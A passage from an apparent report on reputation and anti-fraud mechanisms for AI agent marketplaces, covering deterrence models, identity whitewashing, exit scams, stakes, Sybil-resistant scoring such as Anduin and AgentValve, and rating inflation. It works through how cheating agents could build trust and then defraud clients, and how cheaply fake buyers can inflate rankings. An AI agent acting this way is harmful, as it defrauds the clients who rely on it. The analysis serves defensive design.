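Dellarocas had mail-order auctions in mind, where a cheated buyer almost always notices. If honest sellers fail 1% of the time and cheats fail 99% of the time, a buyer valuation 4% above the cost of effort is enough to deter cheating. The model then predicts that just under 1% of ratings will be negative, close to what researchers had found on eBay. Dellarocas took this as a sign that deterrence worked, but a low share of negative ratings also fits others' suspicion that buyers were afraid to complain.

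### How a good reputation wears off

Buyers in Dellarocas's model know that the seller would cheat whenever cheating was profitable. Real clients may think it possible that an agent never cheats, and its operator can profit from that belief. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proved that this advantage is temporary when outcomes are noisy.

Their main example fits an agent and a series of clients who each hire it once. The agent earns 2 from honest work for a trusting client, 3 from cheating a trusting client, and 1 from cheating a client who takes precautions. Clients prefer to trust only if the agent is likely enough to be honest. If they know that the agent would cheat whenever it paid, the most that a very patient agent can earn on average is:

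2 − failure rate when honest / outcome gap

With success rates of 95% and 80%, this is 1.67, and the missing 0.33 is again due to bad luck. With rates of 95% and 94%, the formula gives −3, which is less than the 1 the agent earns without any trust, so trust cannot develop.

Suppose clients give some probability, however small, to the agent being one that always works honestly. Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1992 that a sufficiently patient agent can then count on nearly the full 2, averaged over its whole future from the first job. Cripps and colleagues found that clients eventually learn, with probability 1, that the agent is an ordinary one, and that behaviour settles into what it could have been if clients had known this from the start.

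The proof works by contradiction. Suppose clients never become certain. Then the agent's record must look like that of an honest agent, so clients will expect honest work and trust it. But by then they have seen so many outcomes that one more hardly affects their opinion, so the agent can cheat a little with almost no damage to its reputation. It will do so, and these small deviations gradually make its record differ from an honest agent's, which is the contradiction. If clients could observe the agent's conduct directly, a single deviation would expose it, and a good reputation could last forever.

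The theorem guarantees that clients find out eventually, but they may find out too late for it to matter to them. With a gap of 0.15, an agent that cheats on every tenth job succeeds 93.5% of the time instead of 95%. By the fixed-sample formula, a client would need about 2,600 outcomes to notice.

Ordinary scoring formulas lose their deterrent effect for a simpler reason, which is that one failure lowers a Beta score less and less as the record grows. Suppose an operator's income rises in proportion to the score, the gain from cheating is 1, the gap is 0.15, the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent does one job per period. To deter cheating after 20 jobs, an agent with a perfect score has to earn about 5 more per period than one with a score of zero. The required difference rises to about 19 after 200 jobs and about 140 after 2,000. With the 10% forgetting rule, it stays at about 9 however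 long the record gets.

Cripps and colleagues see continually renewed uncertainty as the remedy. They point to models in which the long-lived player's character can change at random, so clients always have something left to learn. AI agents come close to fitting these models, since an operator can replace the model behind an identity at any time.

Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, found that showing clients less is another remedy. In this model, a central body sees every past outcome and announces one of a limited number of ratings each period, while buyers never see the outcomes. If there is some initial chance that the seller is committed to good conduct, a suitable set of ratings gives the seller, after any history of outcomes, nearly the income it could earn by binding itself in advance. A coarse grade can keep buyers uncertain enough for the next outcome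 to matter. An agent that drops from the top grade to the middle one after a failure has as much to lose after 2,000 jobs as after 20.

Ekmekci shows that without the uncertainty about the seller, withholding information can't improve on what full information achieves, which agrees with Dellarocas. Some of Ekmekci's rating systems make almost all buyers better off at the seller's expense.

A company that runs a marketplace could adopt such a system because it controls what clients see. ERC-8004 publishes individual ratings on a blockchain, where anyone can read them. If clients were given a coarse grade computed from those ratings, they could still read the ratings themselves, so Ekmekci's assumption that they see only the grade would not hold.

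### Starting over under a new identity

So far the operator has had to live with the consequences of a failure. If it can register a new identity instead, a failure can never cost it more than the difference between its current position and a newcomer's, plus the cost of registering. The deterrence condition becomes:

gain from cheating once ≤ outcome gap × (value of a good record − value of a new identity + cost of registering)

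If clients treat newcomers as well as established agents, only the registration cost discourages an agent from starting over. Dellarocas describes what happens when sellers start with a clean record and can re-register for free. They disappear after their first negative rating, so they have no reason to avoid one. All of them cheat, and buyers bid expecting to be cheated. The eBay model in Cabral and Hortaçsu's *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* likewise implies that sellers with worse records are more likely to leave, possibly to return under another name.

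*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies a large population of players who meet at random, can change identity at will and eventually leave. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players for a while. A player who cheats and returns under a new name has to accept that treatment again.

Friedman and Resnick proved that there is no way to treat newcomers well without restricting identities. In their model, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than the one with dues. The result depends on the assumption that players have a small probability of making mistakes. Without mistakes, a community could trust every newcomer until one cheated and then trust none, and that threat alone would keep newcomers honest. With mistakes, somebody in a large community would soon trigger the punishment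 for everyone.

In Dellarocas's model, re-registering is pointless only if a new seller starts with the worst possible record, and Dellarocas suggests that eBay could start new members with several negative ratings. These dues cost each newcomer least if the system shows only the latest rating. The cost then equals the loss that deters cheating. If cheating gains the seller 1 and there is little discounting, that loss is 6.7 at a gap of 0.15 and 100 at a gap of 0.01. If the system shows 30 ratings, a newcomer starts with 30 negative ones and loses 30 times as much. Dellarocas also proved that no system based on published histories can work with a lower entry cost than the one-rating system.

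### What newcomers pay

Suppose clients pay a new agent only enough to cover its costs for the first 20 periods, and that an established agent makes a profit of 1 per period. At a discount factor of 0.99, the missing profits are worth:

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁹ = 18.2

An operator that cheats now and restarts in the next period loses 0.99 times as much, or 18.0. The waiting time therefore deters cheating for one-time gains of up to about 18 periods' profit. The same wait costs an honest newcomer 18% of the present value of its business, since a profit of 1 per period forever is worth 100 at this discount factor.

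Deterring a gain of 50 periods' profit would take a waiting time of 70 periods. No waiting time can deter a gain of more than 99 periods' profit, because that is the most an established operator can lose.

These figures assume that clients always notice the cheating. Suppose instead that they see only noisy outcomes and drop any identity after one failure, even during the waiting time. An honest agent with a 5% failure rate then also has to start over from time to time. This lowers the value of an established honest business from 100 to 41, and each failure costs it about 12. The rule also deters very little cheating. It deters gains of up to 1.8 periods' profit when the outcome gap is 0.15, but only about a tenth of one period's profit when the gap is 0.01.

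Friedman and Resnick discussed two ways to spare newcomers the dues, which the lecture slides *Cheap Pseudonyms* list as payments for identifiers and identifier commitments. With an entry fee, clients can treat newcomers well from the start because anyone who restarts has to pay again. To deter the same gain, the fee has to burden newcomers at least as much as the dues would, and it shuts out honest participants who expect to earn little. But the money isn't lost, unlike the value a capable newcomer could have produced during 20 periods without proper work.

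The other remedy is to issue each person one identity per marketplace that they can never replace. An issuer checks that the applicant has not had one before, then signs the new identity without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Clients then know that a newcomer is new without anyone knowing who it is, so they no longer have to distrust newcomers to deter whitewashing.

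For AI agents, the issuer would have to identify operators instead of agents, because one operator can start any number of agents. This is straightforward for a person but harder for a company, since its owners can found another. Operators would also need a way to run several agents under one identity, or their agents' records would have to count against one another.

### Reputations for sale

An operator can also acquire a good record by buying one. *What's in a Name?* (1999) and *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), both by Steven Tadelis, analyse firms whose owners can sell the firm's name. The results apply to ERC-8004 because its identities are transferable tokens.

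One benefit of a market for names is that it helps deter misconduct by operators about to retire. They have no future business to lose, but if they can sell their identities, they have a reason to keep their records clean until the sale. In Tadelis's 2002 model, young and old owners have equally strong incentives to work hard once names can be traded.

However, sorting gets worse. The 1999 paper shows that if clients can't see when a name changes hands, no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy good names. If only good firms bought them, a bought name would be a reliable sign of quality, and bad firms would want one too. The later paper finds that more able owners can't outbid less able ones.

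Transfers of an ERC-8004 token are visible on the blockchain, so a client could discount the record after each sale. That would protect clients against bad buyers, but it would also lower the price of a clean record and so weaken a retiring operator's reason to keep the record clean. Tadelis found that making trades visible can reduce total welfare. An operator can also easily hide a sale by handing over the private key that controls the token or selling the company that holds it.

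Trade in identities also limits the effect of newcomer penalties. If a waiting time costs 18 periods' profit but an aged identity with a good record sells for 5 periods' profit, an operator that cheats and buys a replacement loses only 5. Honest operators leaving the market may be willing to sell their identities cheaply, and anyone who can produce good records with fake ratings could undercut them.

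### An agent that cashes in

The gain from cheating is fixed in the arguments above. In practice, clients entrust more money to an agent with a better reputation, so that agent can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this, with ERC-8004 and x402 as its main application.

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe an agent's reputation. Its level is how good its ratings are, and its maturity is how much recent evidence supports them. An agent gets more business as either number rises, and the same improvement in level adds more business when maturity is higher. In the numerical examples, business is the square root of level × maturity, so an agent with a level of 1 and a maturity of 0.04 gets a fifth of the maximum.

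In each period the agent either works honestly or cashes in. An honest agent earns a fee on its business and chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its future ratings. An agent that cashes in takes a share of the money entrusted to it, pays to re-enter the market and continues with a much lower reputation.

The model has a simple solution in the limit where reputations change very slowly. Honest work is then worth the fee in every future period, or fee × volume / (1 − discount factor). Both this value and the amount the agent can steal grow in proportion to volume, so the comparison depends on which grows faster. A better reputation makes cheating more tempting if:

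share the agent can steal > fee / (1 − discount factor)

Gatta and colleagues' standard example has a fee of 6%, a stealable share of 70%, a re-entry cost of 0.05 and a new identity that attracts 1% of the maximum business. At a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.60, which is below the stealable share, so temptation grows with reputation. An agent with 20% of the maximum business earns 0.12 by staying honest and 0.10 by stealing and starting over. At the maximum, honesty earns 0.60 and stealing earns 0.66. Stealing becomes more profitable at about 45% of the maximum, so the operator behaves well while it builds its reputation and steals once enough clients rely on it, as in an exit scam.

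At a discount factor of 0.95, the right-hand side doubles to 1.20, and working honestly at full volume is worth far more than cashing in. Gatta and colleagues note that the discount factor per interaction moves closer to 1 when clients arrive more often. An agent that does small jobs often is therefore safer than one that does large jobs rarely, even if both have the same score.

The simple rule fails when reputations change quickly. The full numerical solutions match it closely when each period replaces 0.1% of the old reputation. As updates get faster, temptation starts to rise with reputation over some ranges and fall over others.

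In the model, an agent that cheats and keeps its identity retains most of its reputation if the fraud counts as one bad rating among many. This generally makes cheating more attractive than if the agent had to start again from almost nothing. A verified theft should therefore wipe out the agent's score instead of being averaged into it, where 200 earlier successes would hide the theft.

### What stakes add and what they cost

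A stake is money that an operator locks up and forfeits if its agent cheats. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, the stake is a fixed share of the business the agent handles, so it grows with the amount at risk. Locking up the money costs the operator the return that money could have earned elsewhere.

Reputation greatly reduces the stake an agent needs, because the risk of losing future income provides most of the deterrent and the stake only has to provide the rest. If the operator cared only about the current period and locked-up money cost it 3% per period, the stake would have to be about 61% of the volume in the standard example, ignoring the cost of good work. With a discount factor of 0.9 and slow-moving reputations, about 8% is enough to keep the agent honest at every level of business.

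Too large a stake can do harm. A 30% stake at the same 3% cost takes 15% of an honest agent's fee income. Gatta and colleagues prove that as the required stake rises, agents that always stay honest spend the same or less on quality, because extra business becomes less profitable. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. If locking up money is expensive enough, raising the stake can make cheating relatively more attractive for a large agent. In the model, a higher stake never makes an honest agent start cheating, but the proof assumes that the stake costs less than the fee brings in.

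The model also predicts that a higher reputation level leads honest agents to provide equal or lower quality, because they have less left to gain, while greater maturity leads to equal or higher quality. An honest agent with a near-perfect score may therefore try less hard.

A client can also help meet the deterrence condition by holding back payment until delivery, which reduces what the agent can gain from misconduct. ERC-8183, a draft standard from February 2026, supports this on blockchains. The client pays into an escrow account, and an evaluator decides whether the agent gets the money or the client gets it back.

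All of this leaves out bad luck, because Gatta and colleagues replace individual ratings with their expected effect. An honest agent therefore never suffers an undeserved run of failures. A cheating agent always moves to the penalised state and forfeits its stake. This in effect sets the outcome gap to 1, which is a fair approximation for an agent that runs off with its clients' money, since they will notice, but a poor one for an agent that quietly uses a cheaper model or leaks an occasional document.

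Noise considerably increases the stake needed to deter cheating. Suppose an evaluator can see only whether a job failed, and the agent forfeits its stake after every failure. If honest agents succeed 95% of the time and cheating agents 80%, cheating raises the probability of forfeiture by 15 percentage points. To deter cheating as much as an 8% stake would without noise, the operator has to lock up 53% of the volume. An honest agent would then lose an average of 2.7% of its volume per period, out of a fee of 6%. If cheating raised the probability of forfeiture by only one percentage point, the stake would have to be eight times the volume, and honest agents would lose an average of 40% of their volume per period.

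## Scoring rules that resist fake identities

An operator that can register identities freely can use them to praise one another. A marketplace can try to keep fake identities out, but this requires a trusted authority or a test that takes substantial resources. Alternatively, it can use a score that fake identities can't raise much, though such scores also leave out some honest evidence.

### Why a marketplace can't keep fake identities out

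*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studies participants who know one another only through messages. Showing that two identities belong to different parties requires doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

Suppose a marketplace gives every new agent a puzzle that takes a laptop an hour. An operator with the computing power of 1,000 laptops can then pass as 1,000 agents. The marketplace also has to test everyone during the same hour, because if it tests newcomers as they arrive, a single laptop can solve puzzles for any number of identities, one after another.

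Letting established agents vouch for new ones makes fake identities easier to create. If three vouchers are enough, an operator with three identities that have passed the puzzle can admit any number of others. Even an operator with one laptop can cheat if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 300 honest participants, the operator can show a different identity to each group of three and gain 100 identities, each with three honest vouchers.

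Douceur concluded that tests can exclude fake identities only under three conditions. All participants need nearly equal resources, everyone has to test all identities at the same time, and each identity needs more vouchers than there are dishonest participants in the system. Douceur called these conditions unrealistic for large networks, and they are even less realistic for AI agents, whose operators range from hobbyists to companies with data centres.

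An authority that certifies identities avoids the problem of fake ones, and some systems implicitly depend on one. For example, a network that recognises participants by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that allocate those addresses, and a change in how they allocate them can remove the protection.

### Why a score that treats everyone alike fails

If fake identities can't be kept out, the scoring rule has to make them useless. Researchers usually represent ratings as a graph in which each participant is a node and each link records how much one participant trusts another. A scoring rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so renaming the nodes doesn't change the scores. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof.

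Symmetric scoring rules are vulnerable to fake identities because an attacker can copy the whole rating graph. Suppose a market has 50 agents, and one of them registers 50 Sybil identities and makes them rate one another exactly as the real agents have. The graph now has two identical halves, and a symmetric rule must give matching nodes the same score. The Sybil copy of the market's best agent therefore scores as high as the best agent.

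Restricting the attacker to fewer identities doesn't help. The lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) give a stronger theorem that covers attackers who add only one extra node. PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by their links, is one of the scoring rules that fail to resist such attackers.

The theorem does not apply to a rule that starts from particular participants. If the rule starts from the client who asks for the score, every client sees different scores. If it starts from a fixed group of trusted participants, all clients see the same score but have to trust whoever chose the group. The plain mean of all ratings in ERC-8004 would be symmetric, but the contract requires each client to choose which raters to count, so a client can start from raters it knows.

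*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested EigenTrust, which weights each rating by the rater's own reputation, in a simulation where a group of malicious agents praised one another. The results depended heavily on which agents EigenTrust trusted at the start. When it initially trusted all agents equally, attacks succeeded 23.0% of the time, compared with 14.1% when clients ignored reputation and chose at random. When it initially trusted only a few agents known to be honest, attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time.

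### How maximum flow limits fake trust

One way to compute a personal score is to treat trust as a flow through the graph. Each link has a capacity, and an agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the client. Suppose a purchasing agent P knows only Q, and the links are as follows.

| From | To | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| P | Q | 10 |
| Q | X | 3 |
| Q | Y | 2 |
| X | Y | 2 |

X scores 3, because all trust flowing from P to X has to cross the link from Q to X. Suppose X creates 1,000 Sybil identities that each declare a trust of 1,000 in X. X still scores 3 under maximum flow, because P's trust can reach the Sybil identities only through X. To score higher, X has to persuade an honest participant to trust it more. A rule that counts favourable ratings would instead put X far ahead of everyone once it had created the Sybil identities.

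The max-flow min-cut theorem gives the general principle. A cut is any set of links whose removal would separate the client from the agent, and the maximum flow equals the total capacity of the smallest cut. An attacker can add any number of links on its own side without changing the capacity of the links that lead into that side.

The theorem protects X's score but not the ranking. Y scores 4, since 2 units reach it directly from Q and 2 more through X. If X withdraws its trust in Y, Y drops to 2 and X overtakes it. In Loiseau's terms, maximum flow is "value-sybilproof" but not "rank-sybilproof".

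A rule called PathRank is both. It ranks agents by the best single chain of trust leading to them. Any agent that could break another agent's best chain is part of that chain, so it already ranks higher and has nothing to gain by breaking it. However, PathRank gives no extra credit to an agent with several independent chains leading to it, although that would normally be good evidence in its favour.

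Whether a rule counts as resistant also depends on the definition of a successful attack. Seuken and Parkes proved in 2011 that reputation rules with three particular properties can't prevent "strongly beneficial" Sybil attacks. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues later showed that this result does not hold under a more rigorous definition of the attacker's benefit.

Maximum flow also doesn't limit how much money a client can lose to many Sybil identities combined. Each of X's 1,000 Sybil identities can have a score of 3 as well, because the same 3 units of trust can flow on to any of them. A client that risks up to 3 on every identity with that score could lose 3,000. A system can prevent this by using up capacity with each payment, as in Post, Shah and Mislove's *Bazaar*, a 2011 design for online marketplaces. It approves a sale only if the flow between buyer and seller covers the price, and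 holds that capacity until the buyer reports how the sale went.

### What resistance costs in honest information

A new honest rater looks just like a new fake one, so any rule that limits newcomers ignores some honest ratings. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami measured this loss for systems that recommend products. In their algorithm, the Influence Limiter, raters start with almost no influence and gain more as their ratings prove useful. According to a research summary by IGERT, a US programme for training doctoral students, Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any recommendation algorithm that withstands n fake raters must, in the worst case, discard about log n information from every genuine rater.

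A simplified calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. To keep 1,000 fake raters from having more combined influence than one established rater, each newcomer must start with a thousandth of an established rater's influence. If that influence doubles with every bit of useful information, a genuine newcomer needs to supply about 10 bits before its ratings count fully. Protecting against a million fake raters raises this to about 20 bits, only twice as many.

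Ten bits can still require many outcomes when those outcomes are noisy. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be good or bad. If good agents succeed 95% of the time and bad ones 80%, each outcome gives about 0.04 bits of information about which kind the agent is, so 10 bits correspond to about 250 outcomes. If the success rates are 95% and 93%, 10 bits correspond to about 7,800 outcomes.

Other designs limit harm rather than influence. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol that caps the damage from each malicious user, with a loss per user that doesn't grow with the size of the community. But the cap applies to each user separately, so it protects less where one operator can pose as many users.

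### Anduin: ratings from payments

Clients pay an agent even if they never rate it. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked in *Anduin* whether payment records alone could produce ratings that no one can cheaply inflate with fake identities. The research comes from Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used in most x402 payments.

The data cover 16 blockchains over 157 days, from 23 March to 26 August 2026. They show 162,882 buyers making about 66 million x402 payments to 50,390 providers. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

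To rate an unfamiliar provider for a buyer, Anduin looks for co-users, meaning other buyers who have paid at least one of the buyer's existing providers. Trust flows from the buyer to an existing provider, then to a co-user of that provider, then to the unfamiliar provider. In the simplest version, the capacity of each step is the amount of money paid.

Suppose a buyer has paid a familiar translation service $4. One co-user has paid that service $8 and an unfamiliar summarising service $8, while another has paid each of them $1. Ramji and colleagues propose three ways to score the summarising service:

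- Plain flow gives it 4, because everything has to pass through the $4 that the buyer itself has spent.
- Summed flow lets each co-user draw on the buyer's $4 separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5.
- Amplified flow multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of co-users who have paid both services and lets them share the result, which gives 8.

All three make an attacker spend real money. An operator can move funds between its own wallets for just the network fee, about $0.017 on average. But a fake buyer becomes a co-user only by paying a provider that the real buyer already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back.

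Simpler rules lack this protection. If a marketplace ranks providers by their number of buyers, the attacker can pay itself from many wallets. Collaborative filtering here means counting the co-users who have paid a provider, and it counts a fake buyer after a payment of any size. Adding up what co-users have spent at the new provider is worse, since one fake co-user can make a huge payment to its own operator.

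### What the proof guarantees

Let m be the total that the attacker's fake buyers have paid to providers the real buyer knows. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's rating can't exceed m under any of the three rules. Every route from the real buyer to the attacker's service passes through a fake buyer, and no more can flow into the fake buyers than they have paid. Splitting the same money among 1,000 identities doesn't change m.

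Plain flow has a further cap. A rating can never exceed the buyer's own total spending, even if the attacker spends far more.

The proof counts payments to honest providers as a loss, but the attacker receives services in return. If an operator needs translations anyway, or can resell them, the attack costs less than an estimate based on m.

### The test on 813 buyers

Ramji and colleagues computed ratings from the 90 days before 21 June 2026. They then checked how often the first new provider each buyer paid in the following 30 days had been at the top of that buyer's list. The lists averaged 381 candidates, so a random order would put that provider first about 0.3% of the time.

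The study measured resistance by adding a malicious provider to the data, allowing it unlimited fake buyers, and calculating the least it would have to spend to reach a given position for all 813 buyers in the test.

| Rule | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Co-users' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
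| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow is about as accurate as collaborative filtering, given a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points with 813 buyers. Taking first place costs 23 times as much under amplified flow, or 20% of the $41,331 the buyers had spent. Plain flow has the strongest guarantee but ranks poorly, because it produced ties for 78% of buyers. It discards the evidence that several co-users chose the same provider.

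Ramji and colleagues also report an accuracy of 23.6% for a version of amplified flow that uses the logarithm of the amounts paid, but the attack costs apply to the version in the table. Counting the days on which a buyer paid a provider raised accuracy to 25.5%. An attacker would then have to wait as well as pay, but Ramji and colleagues did not estimate the cost of waiting.

Attacks on selected buyers are cheaper. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place on its list for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. The same attack would cost $1.86 under collaborative filtering. Clients that compare several providers are also cheaper to reach, since a place in the top 25 for all 813 buyers costs $554 under amplified flow.

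### What the test leaves open

This test measures how accurately a rule predicts whom a buyer will pay next, not how well it finds good providers. A rule could score well by favouring providers that are fashionable or heavily advertised. With x402, a buyer also authorises the payment before receiving the service, so the payment shows that the buyer chose the provider, not that the buyer was satisfied. Repeat purchases would be better evidence of satisfaction, but 51% of the buyer–provider pairs had only one payment.

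The 813 buyers are also a small and unusual group. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day data, only 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days, and only 813 of those tried an established provider that was new to them. Of those 813, 9% chose a provider that wasn't on their list. A buyer without past payments gets no ratings, and a new provider has none until a co-user pays it.

The most serious weakness is that the proof assumes no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker. An operator that provides good service at first will have honest customers. It earns money from their payments, which also raise its rating above m, and the rating stays up for a while after the service turns bad.

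If the operator has already served the buyer it wants to deceive, the cap no longer holds for the two more accurate rules, summed and amplified flow. Suppose the buyer once paid the operator's translation service $1. The operator then creates 1,000 fake buyers, who each pay $1 to the translation service and $1 to another service the operator owns. All of this money stays with the operator, which pays about $34 in fees. Summed and amplified flow both give the second service a rating of 1,000. Plain flow still limits the rating to what the buyer has spent.

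Other simulated attackers did good work first, then exploited the reputation it earned them. In the study by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, malicious agents built a reputation for writing code and then moved to security reviews, where they delivered bad work. Attacks succeeded 37.6% of the time when clients used one EigenTrust score for all kinds of task, compared with 21.8% when clients chose agents at random. The EigenTrust result was worse even though the score started from honest agents.

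### AgentValve: limiting the money at risk

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) builds on Bazaar and uses maximum flow to decide whether to allow a payment. A smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) approves a payment only if links with enough free capacity connect the buyer and provider. It then reserves that capacity so no other payment can use it.

In the earlier example, P's total outstanding payments to X and its Sybil identities could never exceed 3. Zhang, Luo and Kate tested this with up to 10,000 Sybil identities. The amount at risk grew 10,000-fold under two rules that convert favourable feedback into a spending limit, but stayed the same under AgentValve.

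A positive report from the buyer frees the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to provider, with a capacity equal to the payment. A negative report destroys the reserved capacity. If the buyer submits no report before a deadline, the contract frees the reserved capacity.

These rules don't separate good agents from bad ones. A provider that succeeds on 80% of $1 jobs gains an average of $0.80 of trust per job and loses $0.20, so its limit keeps growing by $0.60 per job. For a provider that succeeds 95% of the time, the limit grows by $0.90 per job.

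The limit also covers only the money at risk at one moment, as Zhang, Luo and Kate acknowledge, so it doesn't cap losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the contract frees the capacity and the provider can cheat again. If a translation agent secretly leaks documents, positive reports from unsuspecting clients would even raise its limit.

Malicious buyers can also attack honest participants by submitting false negative reports, which destroy capacity along the whole route. They first need honest agents to trust them, and can earn that trust only by paying those agents. If routes have at most eight links, a malicious buyer can destroy no more than $7 of honest capacity for every dollar it has paid to honest agents.

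New providers enter AgentValve through designated participants called TrustRoots, which the design assumes are honest. A provider pays a nonrefundable fee and receives an equal amount of trust. AgentValve thus relies on both remedies that Douceur's result leaves available, a trusted party and a cost.

For now, the trust network may have too few links for this to work well. Zhang, Luo and Kate built one from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. They sampled 100 possible payments of up to about $12. The network couldn't carry 44 of them by any route, and their software approved 50 with the most generous route limits. It approved nearly all payments on larger, denser artificial networks.

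Approving a typical payment would also cost $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum. That is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment, so the method suits larger purchases better than the one-cent payments in Anduin's data.

### Proofs of personhood

Marketplaces could instead return to limiting how many identities each person can get. A proof of personhood, or personhood credential, works like the irreplaceable identities that Friedman and Resnick discussed. Its issuer acts as the trusted authority and gives each real person only one.

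Such credentials could make simple scoring rules much safer. Under collaborative filtering, an attacker can rank first for Anduin's largest buyer by spending $1.86, which covers about 55 fake buyers making two tiny payments each. If every buyer needed its own credential, the attacker would have to recruit about 55 people. At $10 per person, that would cost about $550, compared with $291 for the same attack under amplified flow.

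An operator with several agents would need a way to link them to one credential. Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose an identifier computed from the operator's verified identity, the agent's program and its configuration, which can include the model and prompt. Operators would have to register each update as a new version, so clients could see when an agent with a good record had changed.

Ramji and colleagues point out that credentials certify identity, not quality of service. An operator with a single verified identity can still do poor work, and clients need as many outcomes to detect it as they would without the credential.

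## Field evidence from marketplaces with human sellers

Reputation scores can mislead even without fake identities. On marketplaces where people rate one another, genuine customers often leave better ratings than their experience justifies. Some sellers pay real customers for praise, and others quit the marketplace once their ratings fall. Researchers have measured these behaviors on eBay, Airbnb, Amazon and freelance job sites, whose records go back much further than any for AI agents.

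### Nearly everyone gets top marks

In 1999, eBay buyers could rate a seller as positive, neutral or negative after each sale. *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) analysed 36,233 sales of items listed on a single day that February. Buyers left a rating for about 52% of these sales, and 99.1% of those ratings were positive.

Complaints were rare, but they helped predict which sales would go badly. Resnick and Zeckhauser estimated how likely a sale was to end in a neutral or negative rating, given the seller's record. The probability was 1.91% for a newcomer, 0.18% for a seller with 100 positive ratings and no complaints, and 0.53% for a seller with 100 positive ratings and three complaints. eBay's headline score at the time was the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, so the two experienced sellers would have had almost the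 same score even though the estimated risk was about three times as high for one as for the other.

A buyer who used these estimates to skip the riskier half of the sales would have avoided about 82% of the sales that ended in a complaint. But complaints were so rare that fewer than one in a hundred of the skipped sales would have led to one. A buyer loses little by skipping good sales when there are plenty of other auctions, but a marketplace that banned sellers on the same evidence would mostly ban honest ones.

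Ratings on Airbnb are also very high. In *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, Zervas, Proserpio and Byers collected the average ratings of about 200,000 properties in 2015 and a million in 2018. The share with at least 4.5 stars out of 5 was 94% in 2015 and 91% in 2018. Only 26% of hotels on TripAdvisor were rated that highly in 2015.

This doesn't prove that Airbnb guests are lenient, because they may enjoy their stays more than hotel guests do. Holiday rentals on TripAdvisor also get high ratings, and 84% had at least 4.5 stars in 2015. Zervas and colleagues therefore used locations and names to match 2,234 Airbnb listings with the same properties on TripAdvisor. Even among these, 14% more properties had at least 4.5 stars on Airbnb than on TripAdvisor.

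A property's ratings on the two sites were only weakly correlated. One possible reason is that the two groups of guests want different things. Another is that when most average ratings are within half a star of each other, a few unusually strict or generous guests can change a property's rank.

### Ratings rise faster than satisfaction

Only a long record of ratings can show whether raters have become more generous. In *Reputation Inflation* (2020), Filippas, Horton and Golden studied a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry. Between 2007 and 2016, the share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85%, and the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces they had data on.

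Freelancers may have improved over those years. To distinguish better work from more lenient rating, Filippas and colleagues compared the star ratings with two other measures of the same employers' satisfaction.

The platform added a private question to its feedback form, asking employers whether they would hire the freelancer again. Employers knew that freelancers and other employers would not see their answers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave a public rating of three stars or less. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave more than four stars. Employers who answered favorably in private almost never gave a bad public rating. From June 2014 to February 2015, private scores fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose slightly.

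The other measure used the text of the reviews. Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the wording, then applied it to later ones. From 2006 to 2016, the actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, while the average predicted from the wording rose only to 4.25. By this measure, about two thirds of the increase was inflation. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. The true share is higher if employers' language also became more generous.

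Inflation makes old and new ratings hard to compare. An average of 3.74 stars was typical for a freelancer in early 2007 but would have looked very bad in 2016. If a score counts all ratings equally, a competent seller with a long history can look worse than an equally competent newcomer, and may gain by starting again under a new name. The labour market reduced this problem by displaying the average for the last six months more prominently than the lifetime average. Inflation also causes a fixed threshold to flag fewer and fewer sellers.

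### Why unhappy customers leave good ratings

One cause is fear of retaliation. In the eBay data, sellers gave buyers a negative rating 1.2% of the time overall, but 19.4% of the time after a buyer had complained about them. Sellers could also discourage complaints by giving the buyer a positive rating first. When a satisfied seller did this, 0.07% of buyers complained, compared with 0.81% when a satisfied seller waited. Resnick and Zeckhauser note that both patterns have innocent explanations. A lost parcel annoys both sides, and sellers who rate promptly may also communicate better.

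Retaliatory ratings can't explain rating inflation on the labour market, because the platform revealed both sides' ratings at the same time. Employers may inflate ratings because they dislike harming a freelancer's prospects. Filippas and colleagues were able to test this because the platform began to publish each freelancer's average private score in March 2015. It updated the average only after five new scores had come in, so freelancers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which score.

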